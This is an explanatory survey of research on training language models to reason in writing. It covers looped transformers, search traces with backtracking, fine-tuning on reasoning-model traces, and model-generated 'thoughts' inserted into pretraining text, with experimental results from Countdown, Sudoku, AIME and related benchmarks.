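Astra's improvement may not come from size. OpenAI has not published Astra's parameter count, and press reports suggest that it is a looped transformer, which sends its intermediate results through the same layers more than once. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs 22 layers twice, giving it the depth of 44 layers with the parameters of 22. Looping would help with the problem of stored copies, since a fact held in an early layer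 becomes available again on the second pass. Subramani thinks this may explain the multi-hop results. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looping but attributes most of its performance to better training methods and data.

The number of steps a model can take without writing them down remains limited. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* measures this limit as the longest chain of operations that does not pass through something people can read, such as a written token. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Doubling the depth, by adding layers or looping through existing ones, roughly doubles the computation for every token, even simple ones such as commas.

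Writing a single token before the answer also doubles the number of operations the network can do in sequence, and writing a hundred multiplies it by about a hundred. Only the token itself passes from the end of one forward pass to the start of the next, which is very little information but enough for many problems. Writing down "Ulm", "Danube" and "Belgrade" would turn the question Astra got right 20 percent of the time into the one it always got right.

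## Training on deliberation that has been written out

Another way to deal with missing steps is to write them down and train on them. The steps can come from the log of a search program, from a language model that already reasons at length, or from people, who have contributed by far the least to date.

### Paying people to record their thoughts

In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started the Visible Thoughts Project. It hoped to make language models easier to understand by training them to write down thoughts that people could read and change. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten acceptable training examples and up to $1 million more to anyone who could produce a hundred.

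Each example was the record of a text adventure, in which a player types actions and a "dungeon master" describes what happens. Before each passage of the story, the author had to write what the dungeon master was thinking. In MIRI's sample, the player hears a shout at a magical academy and asks a roommate, Lior, what it was. In the written thoughts, a fire mage called Morven has just found a zombie, and Lior knows Morven's voice but doesn't know about the zombie. In the story, Lior says it sounded like Morven and hopes the academy isn't about to burn down, so someone who read only the story would not learn why Morven shouted.

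MIRI expected about 250 words of thoughts for every 50-word passage. A full adventure of 1,000 steps would be 300,000 words long and take a skilled author two months, so 100 adventures would take about 20 author-years. Their 30 million words would be tiny next to a pretraining corpus, but MIRI meant to use them only to retrain a model that had already learned from ordinary text.

The instructions allowed but did not require thoughts about getting stuck, such as noticing that the story had nowhere to go and backing up, so an acceptable record might contain no dead ends. An author could also write the story first and make up the thoughts afterwards, which would make them the kind of explanation that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted. MIRI wanted thoughts that helped produce the story, but the finished record looks the same either way. One safeguard would be to have one person write the thoughts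 and another write the passage from them.

By January 2022 MIRI had one successful partial record. For adventures begun after March 2023 it paid $10 a step, half the original rate. It closed the project in May 2024 without reporting a finished dataset or a trained model.

Hu and Clune tested a similar idea, called Thought Cloning, in 2023. Their agent learned to imitate both a thought and an action at each step in a simulated grid world. It learned faster than an agent that imitated only the actions, and its advantage was larger on tasks less like those in training. But a program had generated the thoughts, so Hu and Clune did not have to collect them from people.

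### Search records with the mistakes left in

In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, give an example with the numbers 96, 11, 78 and 22 and the target 16. One solution is

96 − 78 = 18, 22 ÷ 11 = 2, 18 − 2 = 16.

A search program's log of the same puzzle also begins with 96 − 78 = 18. The program then tries 22 − 11 = 11, finds that 18 and 11 give 7 or 29, goes back, tries 18 − 11 = 7 instead, and gets stuck again. Such a log is a crude form of deliberation, and a computer can produce half a million of them.

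In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained two networks of 250 million parameters from scratch on half a million Countdown puzzles. One learned from only the best solution to each puzzle, and the other from logs of 12 search methods, which had found a solution only 57 percent of the time. On new sets of numbers, the network trained on solutions solved 25.7 percent of puzzles and the network trained on logs solved 51.3 percent, even though its training data contained 215,000 fewer correct solutions.

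The network trained on logs did not simply copy one of the 12 methods. The places it searched only moderately matched those searched by the most similar method, with a score of 0.57 where 1 would be a perfect match. It also had to do its own arithmetic and keep track of where it was, and it made about two arithmetic errors per puzzle.

Four numbers allow 1,152 possible sequences of operations. The network trained on solutions had to write a correct sequence on its first try, while the other network could try dozens within a single answer. Some of the other network's advantage may therefore have come from doing more computation on each puzzle.

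Qin and colleagues got the opposite result when they gave both kinds of network the same amount of computation. They used smaller networks, with 17 million parameters, and made the solutions by cutting the failed branches out of the logs. The network trained on logs wrote one long answer of up to 4,096 tokens. The network trained on solutions made many short attempts, and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was right. The network trained on solutions did better at every amount of computation they tested, and usually found a correct answer within ten attempts.

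This depended on having a way to check the attempts. Taking the network's most common answer instead gave about the same accuracy as a single attempt. So the network trained on solutions was still part of a search, and the checking happened outside it. The two studies don't really conflict, because solutions alone were the worse training data when the network had one attempt and the better data when it had many and a program picked out the correct one.

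Checking a Countdown answer takes three arithmetic operations, but checking a mathematical proof written in ordinary prose can take an expert days. When checking is that slow, the model itself has to be able to notice a bad attempt.

Qin and colleagues also found faults in the logs. Their search program solved only 57 percent of the puzzles, and a network that imitates it learns its flaws. Networks trained on logs did not improve when their size increased from 3 million to 144 million parameters, while those trained on solutions kept improving. The logs were also longer than necessary. When the researchers left out one step of each search, so that the network had to do it without writing it out, the network solved 124 of 200 test puzzles instead of 102.

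Long answers also take more computation per token, because each new token draws on all the earlier ones. The researchers' formula implies that their 17-million-parameter network needs nearly 40 percent more computation for one answer of 4,096 tokens than for eight answers of 512.

### Why Sudoku came out differently

The networks trained on logs did better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues used hard puzzles with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in, so a solution takes 50 to 60 further entries, compared with three operations in Countdown. A network that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will get three steps in a row right 73 percent of the time, but 50 in a row only 0.5 percent of the time. If the network can go back, it can keep its first 40 entries after a mistake at the forty-first instead of starting again.

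The researchers tested this explanation by changing the games. They made Countdown deeper by joining two puzzles, so that the first four numbers had to make a fifth and the rest had to reach the final target. The advantage of training on solutions shrank, and at some budgets it disappeared or reversed. They made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. The advantage of training on logs shrank for models with 38 million parameters, but the result was unclear for models with 17 million.

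Depth is probably only part of the explanation. The program that wrote the Sudoku logs solved about 98 percent of the puzzles, so a network that imitated it perfectly would have done equally well. In Countdown, perfect imitation would have failed on more than 40 percent of the puzzles.

Reinforcement learning partly removes this limit. After it, the Countdown network trained on logs solved nearly 70 percent of the test puzzles, more than the program it had learned from. The network trained on solutions became much better at solving a puzzle on the first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra ones no longer helped much. Training on logs can therefore prepare a network for reinforcement learning better than its results beforehand suggest.

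### How many mistakes to include

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly varied the number of mistakes. They fine-tuned existing language models on artificial traces, each with a fixed number of backtracks, where the trace goes down a wrong branch, returns to the last good decision and continues correctly. They then trained all the models with reinforcement learning, so the scores measure how well the traces prepared the models for it. In Arc 1D, the easiest of the three tasks, the model works out a rule from examples and uses it to change a row of coloured cells. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

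| Backtracks in each trace | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 38.6 | 11.8 |
| One | 92.1 | 59.4 | 20.8 |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 89.3 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 91.4 | 31.4 | 28.0 |

The two smaller models that Cai and colleagues tested also did best when trained on traces with no backtracks for Arc 1D and one for Countdown. For Sudoku, one model did best with five and the other with ten. Training sometimes failed completely. The smaller Qwen model solved 28.9 percent of Sudokus after training on traces with five backtracks, but none after training on traces with one or ten.

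Extra mistakes in a trace can do harm because next-token prediction trains the model to predict every token. A model trained on a trace with three mistakes learns to make mistakes as well as to recover from them. Qin and colleagues contrast this with teaching a child, who understands that the aim is to get the right answer, not to make a mistake and fix it.

Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this in *Search, Fail, Recover*. They first train a model on correct solutions, then have it try to continue from various points along them. A checking program marks the attempts. The model then trains on the correct next steps and on the decision to go back, but not on writing the wrong steps. It also practises on its own mistakes, which may differ from those of a search program.

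The clearest test used mazes in which the model could see only the exits from its current position. Nothing showed which exits led to dead ends, so even a perfect reasoner would sometimes choose badly. A model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 3.8 percent of the mazes after training on correct routes alone, and 76.5 percent when the training data also included the failed branches.

The gap was much smaller on puzzles where everything is visible from the start. On small Sudokus of mixed difficulty, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 65 percent after training on solutions alone and 82 percent with the full method. On Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, its score rose from 29 to 50 percent, though the abstract gives the gain as 13 points.

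The failed branches explain only part of this gain. A fresh copy of the model, trained once on all the data the method had collected, solved 69 or 74 percent of the mixed Sudokus, depending on how the method had explored. The rest of the gain seems to have come from the repeated rounds of trying and training. Extra training on failures usually made the model better at choosing where to go back to, but worse at solving the puzzle.

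The windmill problem is more like Sudoku than like the maze. A contestant has all the necessary information from the start, and one with enough insight could go directly to the halving line. A record of failures is most useful to a solver who lacks that insight.

### Traces written by other models

Nobody has an exhaustive search program for mathematics in general, so developers get traces from reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition with 30 questions, the model went from 5 correct answers to 17. Its score on a set of programming problems rose from 48.9 to 57.0 percent. It also began to write "Wait, but" and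 "Alternatively", and to revise its earlier steps.

Other groups used even fewer examples. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (Kou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes two such efforts. For s1, researchers selected 1,000 problems with traces from a pool of 59,000, looking for clean formatting, long reasoning and a wide range of subjects. LIMO used only hundreds of examples, chosen for their difficulty.

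The traces probably get the model to use knowledge and habits it already has, since a thousand examples can't teach much mathematics. Li and colleagues found support for this when they got similar results with LoRA, which adjusted fewer than 5 percent as many parameters. But those habits may not have come from finished human text, since both Li and colleagues and Kou and colleagues used Qwen models, whose mid-training reportedly included a lot of reasoning.

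A model with published training data gives better evidence. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 12 trillion tokens, mostly natural text but also many questions and answers written by a small language model. The team then used 2.7 trillion tokens for mid-training, including many reasoning traces. It had collected more than 250 million mathematics problems, partly from sources that the open project OpenThoughts had studied, and had two other models solve them at length.

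Before mid-training, K2 solved none of the 2025 AIME problems. It scored 17.6, 25.1, 53.2 and 46.9 percent after the four successive stages of mid-training. The score fell in the last stage, which was devoted mainly to very long documents. Llama 3.1 70B, which the team believes had no reasoning data in its mid-training, scored 0.2 percent.

The early version of K2 probably didn't fail the test mainly because it misunderstood the format. With a similar prompt, it solved 78.1 percent of the school word problems in GSM8K. So a large model trained mostly on ordinary text could do school arithmetic but not competition mathematics. Mid-training added many new problems as well as the reasoning about them, so the reasoning traces may not account for all of the improvement.

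### Whether a summary teaches as much as the whole trace

After thinking, a reasoning model usually writes up a solution that, like a textbook answer, leaves out the failed attempts. Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning on 4,618 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview with and without the thinking. They also damaged the traces in several ways. The average in the table covers four sets of mathematics problems, including AIME.

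| Training data | Average (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| Full traces | 66.3 | 40.0 |
| One third of the thinking steps deleted | 62.3 | 23.3 |
| Two thirds deleted | 53.5 | 26.7 |
| All thinking deleted, write-up kept | 49.5 | 13.3 |
| All thinking steps shuffled | 56.1 | 23.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 | 30.0 |
| 70 percent of digits replaced at random | 62.0 | 30.0 |
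| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 | 33.3 |

Training on the polished write-ups alone made the model worse. It had already had a good deal of fine-tuning, and training on another model's short explanations may have disrupted what it had learned. Whatever the cause, the model did not learn from the write-ups what it learned from the full traces.

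Length could explain part of the difference, because a model trained on write-ups will probably write shorter answers and so do less computation. But writing more, in the style of someone thinking, was not enough for the model trained with two thirds of the thinking deleted. It wrote about nine times as much as the original model and used words like "wait" 45 times as often, yet scored lower.

Li and colleagues concluded that the structure of a trace matters but the content of its steps hardly does. The evidence for structure is strong, since shuffling the steps eliminated the entire gain. The small effects of changing the content are harder to interpret. Removing a fifth of the sentences containing words such as "wait" lowered the average to 62.3, while removing half of them gave 65.9. Removing fewer sentences should not lower the average more, so a difference of three or four points may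 well be chance.

The claim about content also has limits. Training on traces with 70 percent of their digits scrambled still helped, but after training on traces with every digit scrambled, the model could no longer do mathematics. Partial scrambling presumably did less harm because the model could already do arithmetic and ignore a line like 1 + 1 = 3. A network learning a method for the first time can't ignore faulty steps, which may be why they did so much damage to next-token prediction in the parity experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues.

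Cai and colleagues found that traces containing mistakes were still useful as preparation for reinforcement learning, but traces paired with the wrong questions were not. When they shuffled the pairs, the models hardly improved in later training, even though every trace was well formed.

Reasoning models often find the right answer and then look for another way to get it, which may be useful even though it looks wasteful. Kou and colleagues had GPT-4o cut these passages from 17,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on what remained. Its score fell from 77.2 to 73.8 percent on 500 competition problems and from 33.8 to 32.0 percent on programming problems. These are losses of about 17 and 7 problems, so the programming result in particular could be chance. Kou and colleagues also used influence functions, the method Ruis and colleagues applied to pretraining documents,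 to estimate the passages' effect, and again found that the passages helped.

A shorter record can still work if it keeps the useful information. Qin and colleagues improved their Countdown network by leaving out a step it could do without writing it out. Beresnev and colleagues' program deleted each failed branch from the model's input, and one version replaced the branch with a note on what the model had tried and why it had failed. With these notes the model solved noticeably more Sudokus, probably because it was less likely to repeat a mistake. A windmill solution with a paragraph on why the convex hull doesn't work would be a similar summary. No experiment covered here compares such summaries with full traces in mathematics.

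The closest test is a small one by Cai and colleagues, who had a stronger model rewrite textbook solutions to competition problems so that each contained one error that was then noticed and corrected. After reinforcement learning, a model with half a billion parameters solved 25.7 percent of new problems if it had trained on the rewritten solutions and 20.8 percent if it had trained on the originals. The stronger model may have improved the solutions in other ways while adding the errors, so this is only weak evidence that the corrected errors helped.

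### How far the habits carry over

Training on mathematics seems to help with programming, and the reverse. Kou and colleagues used influence functions to find that traces about hard mathematics problems made correct programs more likely, and that some programming examples helped with mathematics. They then replaced the easy mathematics in their training set with harder problems from OpenThoughts, and the hard programming with easier tasks. With these changes, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 3 to 6 correct answers out of 30 on AIME 2024, and from 33.8 to 35.3 percent on programming. With a 14-billion-parameter model the gains were smaller, and on AIME 2025 the opposite change to the data worked just as well.

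K2 also improved greatly at logic puzzles, although its traces were mainly about mathematics, with some programming and science. In one kind of puzzle, each of eight people either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver has to work out who is who. K2's score on these puzzles rose from 0.5 percent before mid-training to 82.8 percent after it, and its Countdown score rose from 1.3 to 75.6 percent. But in the stage where K2 did best on AIME, its Countdown score fell from 53.1 to 35.9 percent before recovering, so its puzzle scores did not always rise with its mathematics scores.

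These puzzles are not a clean test of transfer, because the mid-training data also included demonstrations of more than 100 "reasoning behaviours", an idea the K2 team took from research on Countdown. But the large improvement is at least good evidence that a model can apply what it learns from practising written reasoning to problems that look quite different.

Scores on other tests hardly changed. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, K2 scored 74.3 percent before mid-training and 75.2 percent after, and it got slightly worse at choosing sensible endings to everyday stories. The researchers scored both tests by comparing the probabilities K2 gave to the listed answers, so it could not write anything first. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version in which it could write out its reasoning, its score rose from 43.7 to 57.0 percent. K2 seems to have learned from the traces how to reason in writing,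 without adding much to what it knew or could do immediately.

Programming is an exception, since the model writes its answer there too. K2's scores on two programming tests rose by only about four points, even though the traces included programming.

Training on one task can also make a model worse at others. Cai and colleagues had models practise a single puzzle, fine-tuned fresh copies on the resulting traces and gave them more practice. Training on Countdown generally helped with other puzzles, but training on a task about turning a coloured cube helped little and sometimes did harm.

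The effect of traces is much less clear in subjects where a program can't check the answer. The K2 team tried to cover these by having a model apply its reasoning behaviours to everyday questions, such as how to have an epic water fight. The team's example answer gives a quick intuitive response and then a "deliberate" one, which lists things to prepare. Nothing in it is tried and abandoned, so it is closer to a tidy essay than to Tao's thread. Because the team mixed this material with the mathematics traces, K2's scores can't show whether it helped.

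## Reconstructing the missing thinking with a model

The reasoning traces described so far start from a problem, such as a Sudoku or a competition question. Most human writing doesn't come with one, but a language model can read a finished passage and write down thinking that might have led to it. Developers can then train a model on the passage and that thinking together.

### From a passage to the thoughts behind it

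Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, illustrate the difficulty with a text whose next token is the number 890. The number is correct, but deriving it takes polynomial division and some facts about divisors. One competition problem with this answer asks for the largest whole number n for which n + 10 divides n³ + 100. A book might print only the result:

The largest such n is 890.

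A model that has read this sentence could supply the missing steps:

When n is −10, n³ + 100 equals −900, so dividing n³ + 100 by n + 10 leaves a remainder of −900. So n + 10 has to divide 900. The largest divisor of 900 is 900 itself, which makes n equal to 890.

With these steps in front of it, a model in training no longer has to work out 890 in a single forward pass.

Developers cut documents into passages and give them to a generator, the model that writes the thoughts. They insert the thoughts into the text, usually between markers, and leave the original words unchanged. A second model, the student, then learns to predict every token of the combined text.

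Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat the thinking as a hidden variable, much as Xiang and colleagues do in their formula. With X for the passage and Z for the thought, their model is

p(Z, X) = p(Z) · p(X | Z)

This is the probability of having the thought times the probability of writing the passage after having it. A generator instead needs q(Z | X), the probability of a thought given the finished passage.

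Ruan and colleagues train one network to do both jobs. They randomly place each thought before or after its passage, using different markers to indicate the order. The network learns p(Z, X), or how to think and then write, when the thought comes first, and q(Z | X), or how to infer the thinking from a finished text, when the passage comes first. After training, it answers questions in the first order, generating a thought before the answer.

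Other teams use only one order. Ishibashi and colleagues put the thoughts before the passage, while Wang and colleagues put them after the whole document, where they can't help predict it. Wang's team also prompts for an expert's thoughts while analysing the text, not the author's thoughts while writing it, so their student model trains on something closer to a reader's commentary.

### Thoughts compared with paraphrases

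Ruan and colleagues tested their method on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and no special training in mathematical reasoning. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write about 1.1 billion tokens of thoughts for 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. They then trained each version of TinyLlama on 8 billion tokens in total, so most versions repeated their data several times. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

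| Training data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion tokens of different pages | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Paraphrases in four styles | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Paraphrases with detailed reasoning steps | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| Thoughts paired with their own passages | 25.4 | 33.6 |

Training on inferred thoughts gave the best results on both tests, MATH and GSM8K, and beat training on nearly 17 times as much original text. But paraphrases that spelled out the steps produced about 70 percent of the gain on MATH and 55 percent on GSM8K. Ordinary paraphrases from the same generator helped much less. Most of the improvement in data quality on MATH therefore came from writing out more of the reasoning, with less coming from presenting it as somebody's hidden thinking.

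One control mixed the thoughts with unrelated passages. A student that was learning how texts arise from thinking should do much worse under this condition. It kept 85 percent of the gain on MATH but lost almost half on GSM8K, and Ruan and colleagues conclude that the pairing is crucial.

That conclusion is weakened because this version of the data also lacked the markers that set thoughts apart from ordinary text. In another test, the researchers made the student trained on properly paired thoughts reason without the markers. It scored 20.3 percent on MATH and 23.0 percent on GSM8K, close to the student trained on mismatched thoughts. Much of the advantage may therefore come from learning to think in a marked-off space. This test is also imperfect, since a student that has always thought between markers is bound to do worse without them.

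Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured the loss on ordinary web pages with no thoughts in them, a more basic test. Their student model had 300 million parameters and only 200 million tokens of real text, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated the synthetic text. Adding 32 paraphrases of each document lowered the loss as much as having 1.48 times as much real text would have. Cutting each document into equal pieces and inserting 32 thoughts between them was equivalent to having 1.80 times as much.

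This is good evidence that the benefit extends beyond a habit of writing longer answers, because the students wrote nothing during the test. However, joining each document and its paraphrases into one long document, without adding thoughts, was worth 1.64 times as much real text. That is half of the thoughts' advantage over separate paraphrases. Kim and colleagues also note that Ruan and colleagues had seen no improvement in loss on mathematical web text.

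Wang and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, drawn from mathematical and educational web pages. The first was trained on only the original pages, and the second on about a third as many pages, with thoughts added by Qwen3-8B. The first model solved 19.2 percent of the GSM8K problems and 9.1 percent of the MATH problems, while the second solved 50.1 and 21.8 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored 47.0 and 14.1 percent on the same tests.

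The gap grew after both models also trained on 350,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. The model that had started with ordinary pages solved 1 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, and the one that had started with thoughts solved 35.2 percent.

Wang and colleagues also tested training with limited text. They gave each model 10 billion tokens of source text and a training budget of 40 billion tokens. The ordinary model trained on all the text four times, and its scores rose slowly or levelled off. The other model trained on each document once, together with the thoughts generated for it, and its scores kept improving.

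These experiments don't include a comparison with paraphrases by the same generator. Qwen3-8B wrote roughly two thirds of the second model's training text in the main comparison and about three quarters in the test with limited text. Ruan and colleagues' results suggest that paraphrases with steps would also have done much better than repetition.

### Whether the teacher's skill explains the gains

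Qwen3-8B was also much better at math than the models Wang and colleagues trained. Its base version scores 90.7 percent on GSM8K in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026). A student model that reaches 50.1 percent after training on tens of billions of tokens from Qwen3-8B may have picked up some of its skill. That would be distillation, and it would give us no evidence about the thinking behind the original pages.

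Tan and colleagues used an even larger teacher, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, to insert thoughts wherever a text seemed to skip a step. They then trained Llama-3-8B on about 10 billion tokens, either with or without the thoughts. Its average score on five reasoning tests rose from 4.8 percent to 10.0 percent with the plain text and to 22.2 percent with the thoughts.

The same training lowered Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score from 90.7 percent to 82.2 with the plain text and to 63.9 with the thoughts. The thoughts lowered scores more than the plain text did on all four mathematics tests, but less on graduate-level science questions. Thoughts from a strong teacher model evidently do not help every student model. Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern, in which extra training on thoughts helped existing Llama models more than Qwen models, whose earlier training had been heavy on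 reasoning.

Distillation does not seem to be the whole explanation, because a weaker teacher can help more than a stronger one. Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on thoughts from two generators that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The student scored higher on six of eight tests with thoughts from the 1.5-billion-parameter generator than with thoughts from the 7-billion-parameter one. On the 2024 AIME, for example, it solved 17.7 percent of the problems instead of 11.7. Kim and colleagues made the student five times larger, which brought it closer to the generator, and found that the benefit of the added text grew.

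These results are evidence against the view that skill simply passes from a strong model to a weak one. They don't rule out distillation, because the generator was probably still the better reasoner in both cases. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces can be good at laying out solutions, and a smaller teacher may write steps that are easier for a small student to learn.

A better control uses a generator with no more parameters or general knowledge than the student. Ishibashi and colleagues came close to this by using the base model Gemma 2 9B as the student and its instruction-tuned version as the generator. They prepared 150,000 short texts about mathematics and science and another 150,000 from American court opinions. They trained the student on one set or the other, with or without the generated thoughts, and tested it on MMLU.

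The base model scored 65.8 percent overall. Training on the plain scientific texts raised this to 67.3 percent, and adding thoughts raised it to 69.1. The thoughts still helped when students trained on equal numbers of tokens. The difference was much larger on the questions that GPT-4o rated hardest, where students trained with thoughts scored about 52 percent and students trained on plain text about 44.

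The court opinions provide a sharper test, because the generator can hardly have passed on much science in thoughts about protective orders and appeals. Thoughts about legal texts still raised the student's score on science and mathematics questions by 4.3 points, while the plain legal texts raised it by 2.2. The student more likely learned a way of working, such as recalling the relevant facts and checking a conclusion before giving it. The students trained with thoughts also wrote more on hard questions and less on easy ones.

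Even so, the generator had instruction tuning that the student lacked. Such tuning teaches a model to explain its answers, and the thoughts could have passed that habit on to the student. But given five attempts at each GSM8K problem, the student solved 91.7 percent at least once, compared with 85.0 percent for the generator.

Ruan and colleagues went furthest towards removing the teacher. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate thoughts for a starting set of 240 million tokens, then trained TinyLlama on them. TinyLlama then generated thoughts for a separate set of 1.92 billion tokens, producing four candidates per passage in each round and keeping one. After each round, they trained a fresh copy of TinyLlama on the results and used it to generate thoughts in the next. This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard method that alternates between estimating hidden variables and refitting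 the model.

The choice among the four candidates is random but weighted. The weight of a thought is

w = p(Z) · p(X | Z) / q(Z | X)

Suppose the passage is the sentence about 890, and the network has proposed two thoughts. One derives the answer from the remainder, as above. The other begins "Try n = 890" and confirms that it works. Say that either thought makes the printed answer 90 percent likely, and that the network, having seen the answer, proposes each with probability 1 in 100. They differ in p(Z), the chance of having the thought before seeing the answer. Let that be 1 in 1,000 for the derivation and 1 in a million for the lucky guess. Then

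w(derivation) = 0.001 × 0.9 / 0.01 = 0.09

w(guess) = 0.000001 × 0.9 / 0.01 = 0.00009

and the network is 1,000 times as likely to keep the derivation. If its proposals already matched what p(Z, X) implies, all the weights would be equal and the choice would make no difference. The weighting helps by correcting thoughts that the network proposes too often or too rarely.

The students' scores on MATH rose for three rounds and then levelled off, though the fourth round still brought a gain after fine-tuning on the task. Students from every round beat students trained on the plain text with the same amount of computation. Choosing among more candidates also led to better students, up to eight, the most the researchers tried. GPT-4o-mini contributed the same starting set to every round, so its skill can't explain why later rounds did better.

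This is the strongest evidence against the teacher explanation, but it comes from one small model and a few billion tokens of mathematics. The students' GSM8K scores, measured with a few worked examples and no fine-tuning, also fell from round to round, although they stayed above those of students trained on plain text. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text made the model worse at everyday language, which word problems require.

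### Thoughts written with the conclusion in view

The thought that begins "Try n = 890" contains no false statement. If n is 890, then n + 10 is 900, and n³ + 100 is 704,969,100, which is 900 × 783,299. But nobody would start there without knowing the answer. The thought is a rationalisation, a justification made up afterwards and presented as the way the answer was found. A student trained on such thoughts would learn to open with the answer, which it can't do on a problem it has not seen solved.

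*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes anchoring, in which a generator that can see the answer tends to justify it instead of deriving it. Its traces then differ from those the student model will need when it has to work without the answer.

The examples in Ishibashi and colleagues' paper show how hard it can be to tell the difference. In one, a court explains that it will remove certain details from its decision because they would put two security companies at a competitive disadvantage. The generated thought begins with a general argument about confidentiality, followed by the objection that this is too generic, then an "Aha!" and the argument about competitive harm. The judge may have had that reason in mind from the beginning. The hesitation makes the text look like deliberation, but the generator already had the conclusion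 it was supposed to reach.

A more convincing example is the algebra lemma whose whole printed proof is that it follows from the definitions. The generator first puts the coefficients in K, a number system larger than E, when the argument needs them to be in E. A few lines later it checks whether the result really follows, and gives the right reason. This correction could teach a student to check its work, whether or not the lemma's author ever made the same mistake.

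An experiment in *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) suggests that learning from a teacher that can see the answer can make a student less accurate. The student was Qwen3-4B, a model that already reasoned at length, and the teacher was a copy of it that could see worked solutions, so the teacher's only advantage was the solutions. After training, the student's accuracy fell from 73.5 to 63.7 percent on the 2024 AIME and from 64.7 to 53.9 percent on the 2025 AIME. When the researchers switched off the student's long thinking during training, its accuracy fell only slightly.

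This is plausibly because a teacher model that has the solution doesn't need to explore, and so discourages the exploration that the student depends on. The method differs from training on inferred thoughts because the student generated the attempts itself, and it might have harmed a weaker student less. Still, the result is a reason for caution about applying the idea to models that already reason well, as are Tan and colleagues' results with Qwen3-8B.

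The weights that Ruan and colleagues use offer some protection, because they penalise a thought that would have been unlikely before the passage was in view. They would penalise a thought that gives 890 at once. They are less likely to penalise a thought that contains a series of suspiciously good choices, such as going straight to the remainder, because the network learned what a normal thought looks like from thoughts that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the passage in view.

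*REER-PT* (Que, Shi and colleagues, 2026) selects thoughts by whether they help to predict the text. It looks for sentences that a language model predicts poorly, about one in every 1,000 tokens, and discards those that nobody could infer from the context, such as one that gives an arbitrary name or date. For each remaining sentence, a generator writes several notes on how the earlier text leads to it. The generator then rewrites the notes piece by piece, and the method keeps whichever version makes the continuation easiest to predict. If no version helps, the text is left unchanged.

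A note could pass this test by revealing the continuation, so the generator also removes notes that repeat or closely paraphrase it. Exact copying was rare, with an average of 0.05 percent of the 13-word sequences in a note also appearing in the source document.

The notes that survived lowered the perplexity of the text after them from 24.8 to 20.5. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so the loss fell by about 0.19 nats per token. The notes are therefore informative, but they may not contain the missing reasoning. The text after a note is usually about 1,000 tokens long, and a note that only named the subject of that text and introduced some of its vocabulary would also make the text easier to predict.

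Que and colleagues then trained two models with 680 million parameters, one on the original text and one on the text with notes. The second did better on all 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning, by 0.36 to 2.07 points, and worse on all three programming tests, by 1.8 to 2.7 points. They think the notes interrupted programs in the training data and taught the model to mix explanations into its code. The gains are small, and the second model had trained on nearly 4 percent more tokens. They didn't train a model on notes that had failed the perplexity test, so the experiment can't show whether selecting the notes mattered.

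### Reconstructing the writing of whole papers

*Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 1.8 million scientific papers. For each paper, a model wrote a request for it, a plan, some deliberation before every section, and a review of the whole before the abstract. The original sections stayed word for word. The additions increased the text from 30 billion tokens to nearly 60 billion.

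They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a sample of this material mixed with general web text, and trained another copy on the same papers without additions. They then fine-tuned both for writing in the same way. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the copy trained on plain papers averaged 52.1 on four writing benchmarks, barely more than the 51.9 of a model that was not trained on the papers. The models trained on the reconstructed process averaged between 53.5 and 54.3. Two other judging models also preferred them.

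General reasoning hardly changed. After fine-tuning on reasoning traces, these models averaged between 45.7 and 46.8 percent on five tests, compared with 46.3 percent for a model that received only the fine-tuning. A model given extra web text instead of papers fell to 44.3 percent. Xu and colleagues did not report reasoning scores for the model trained on plain papers, so it isn't clear whether the added deliberation prevented a similar drop or the papers alone would have.

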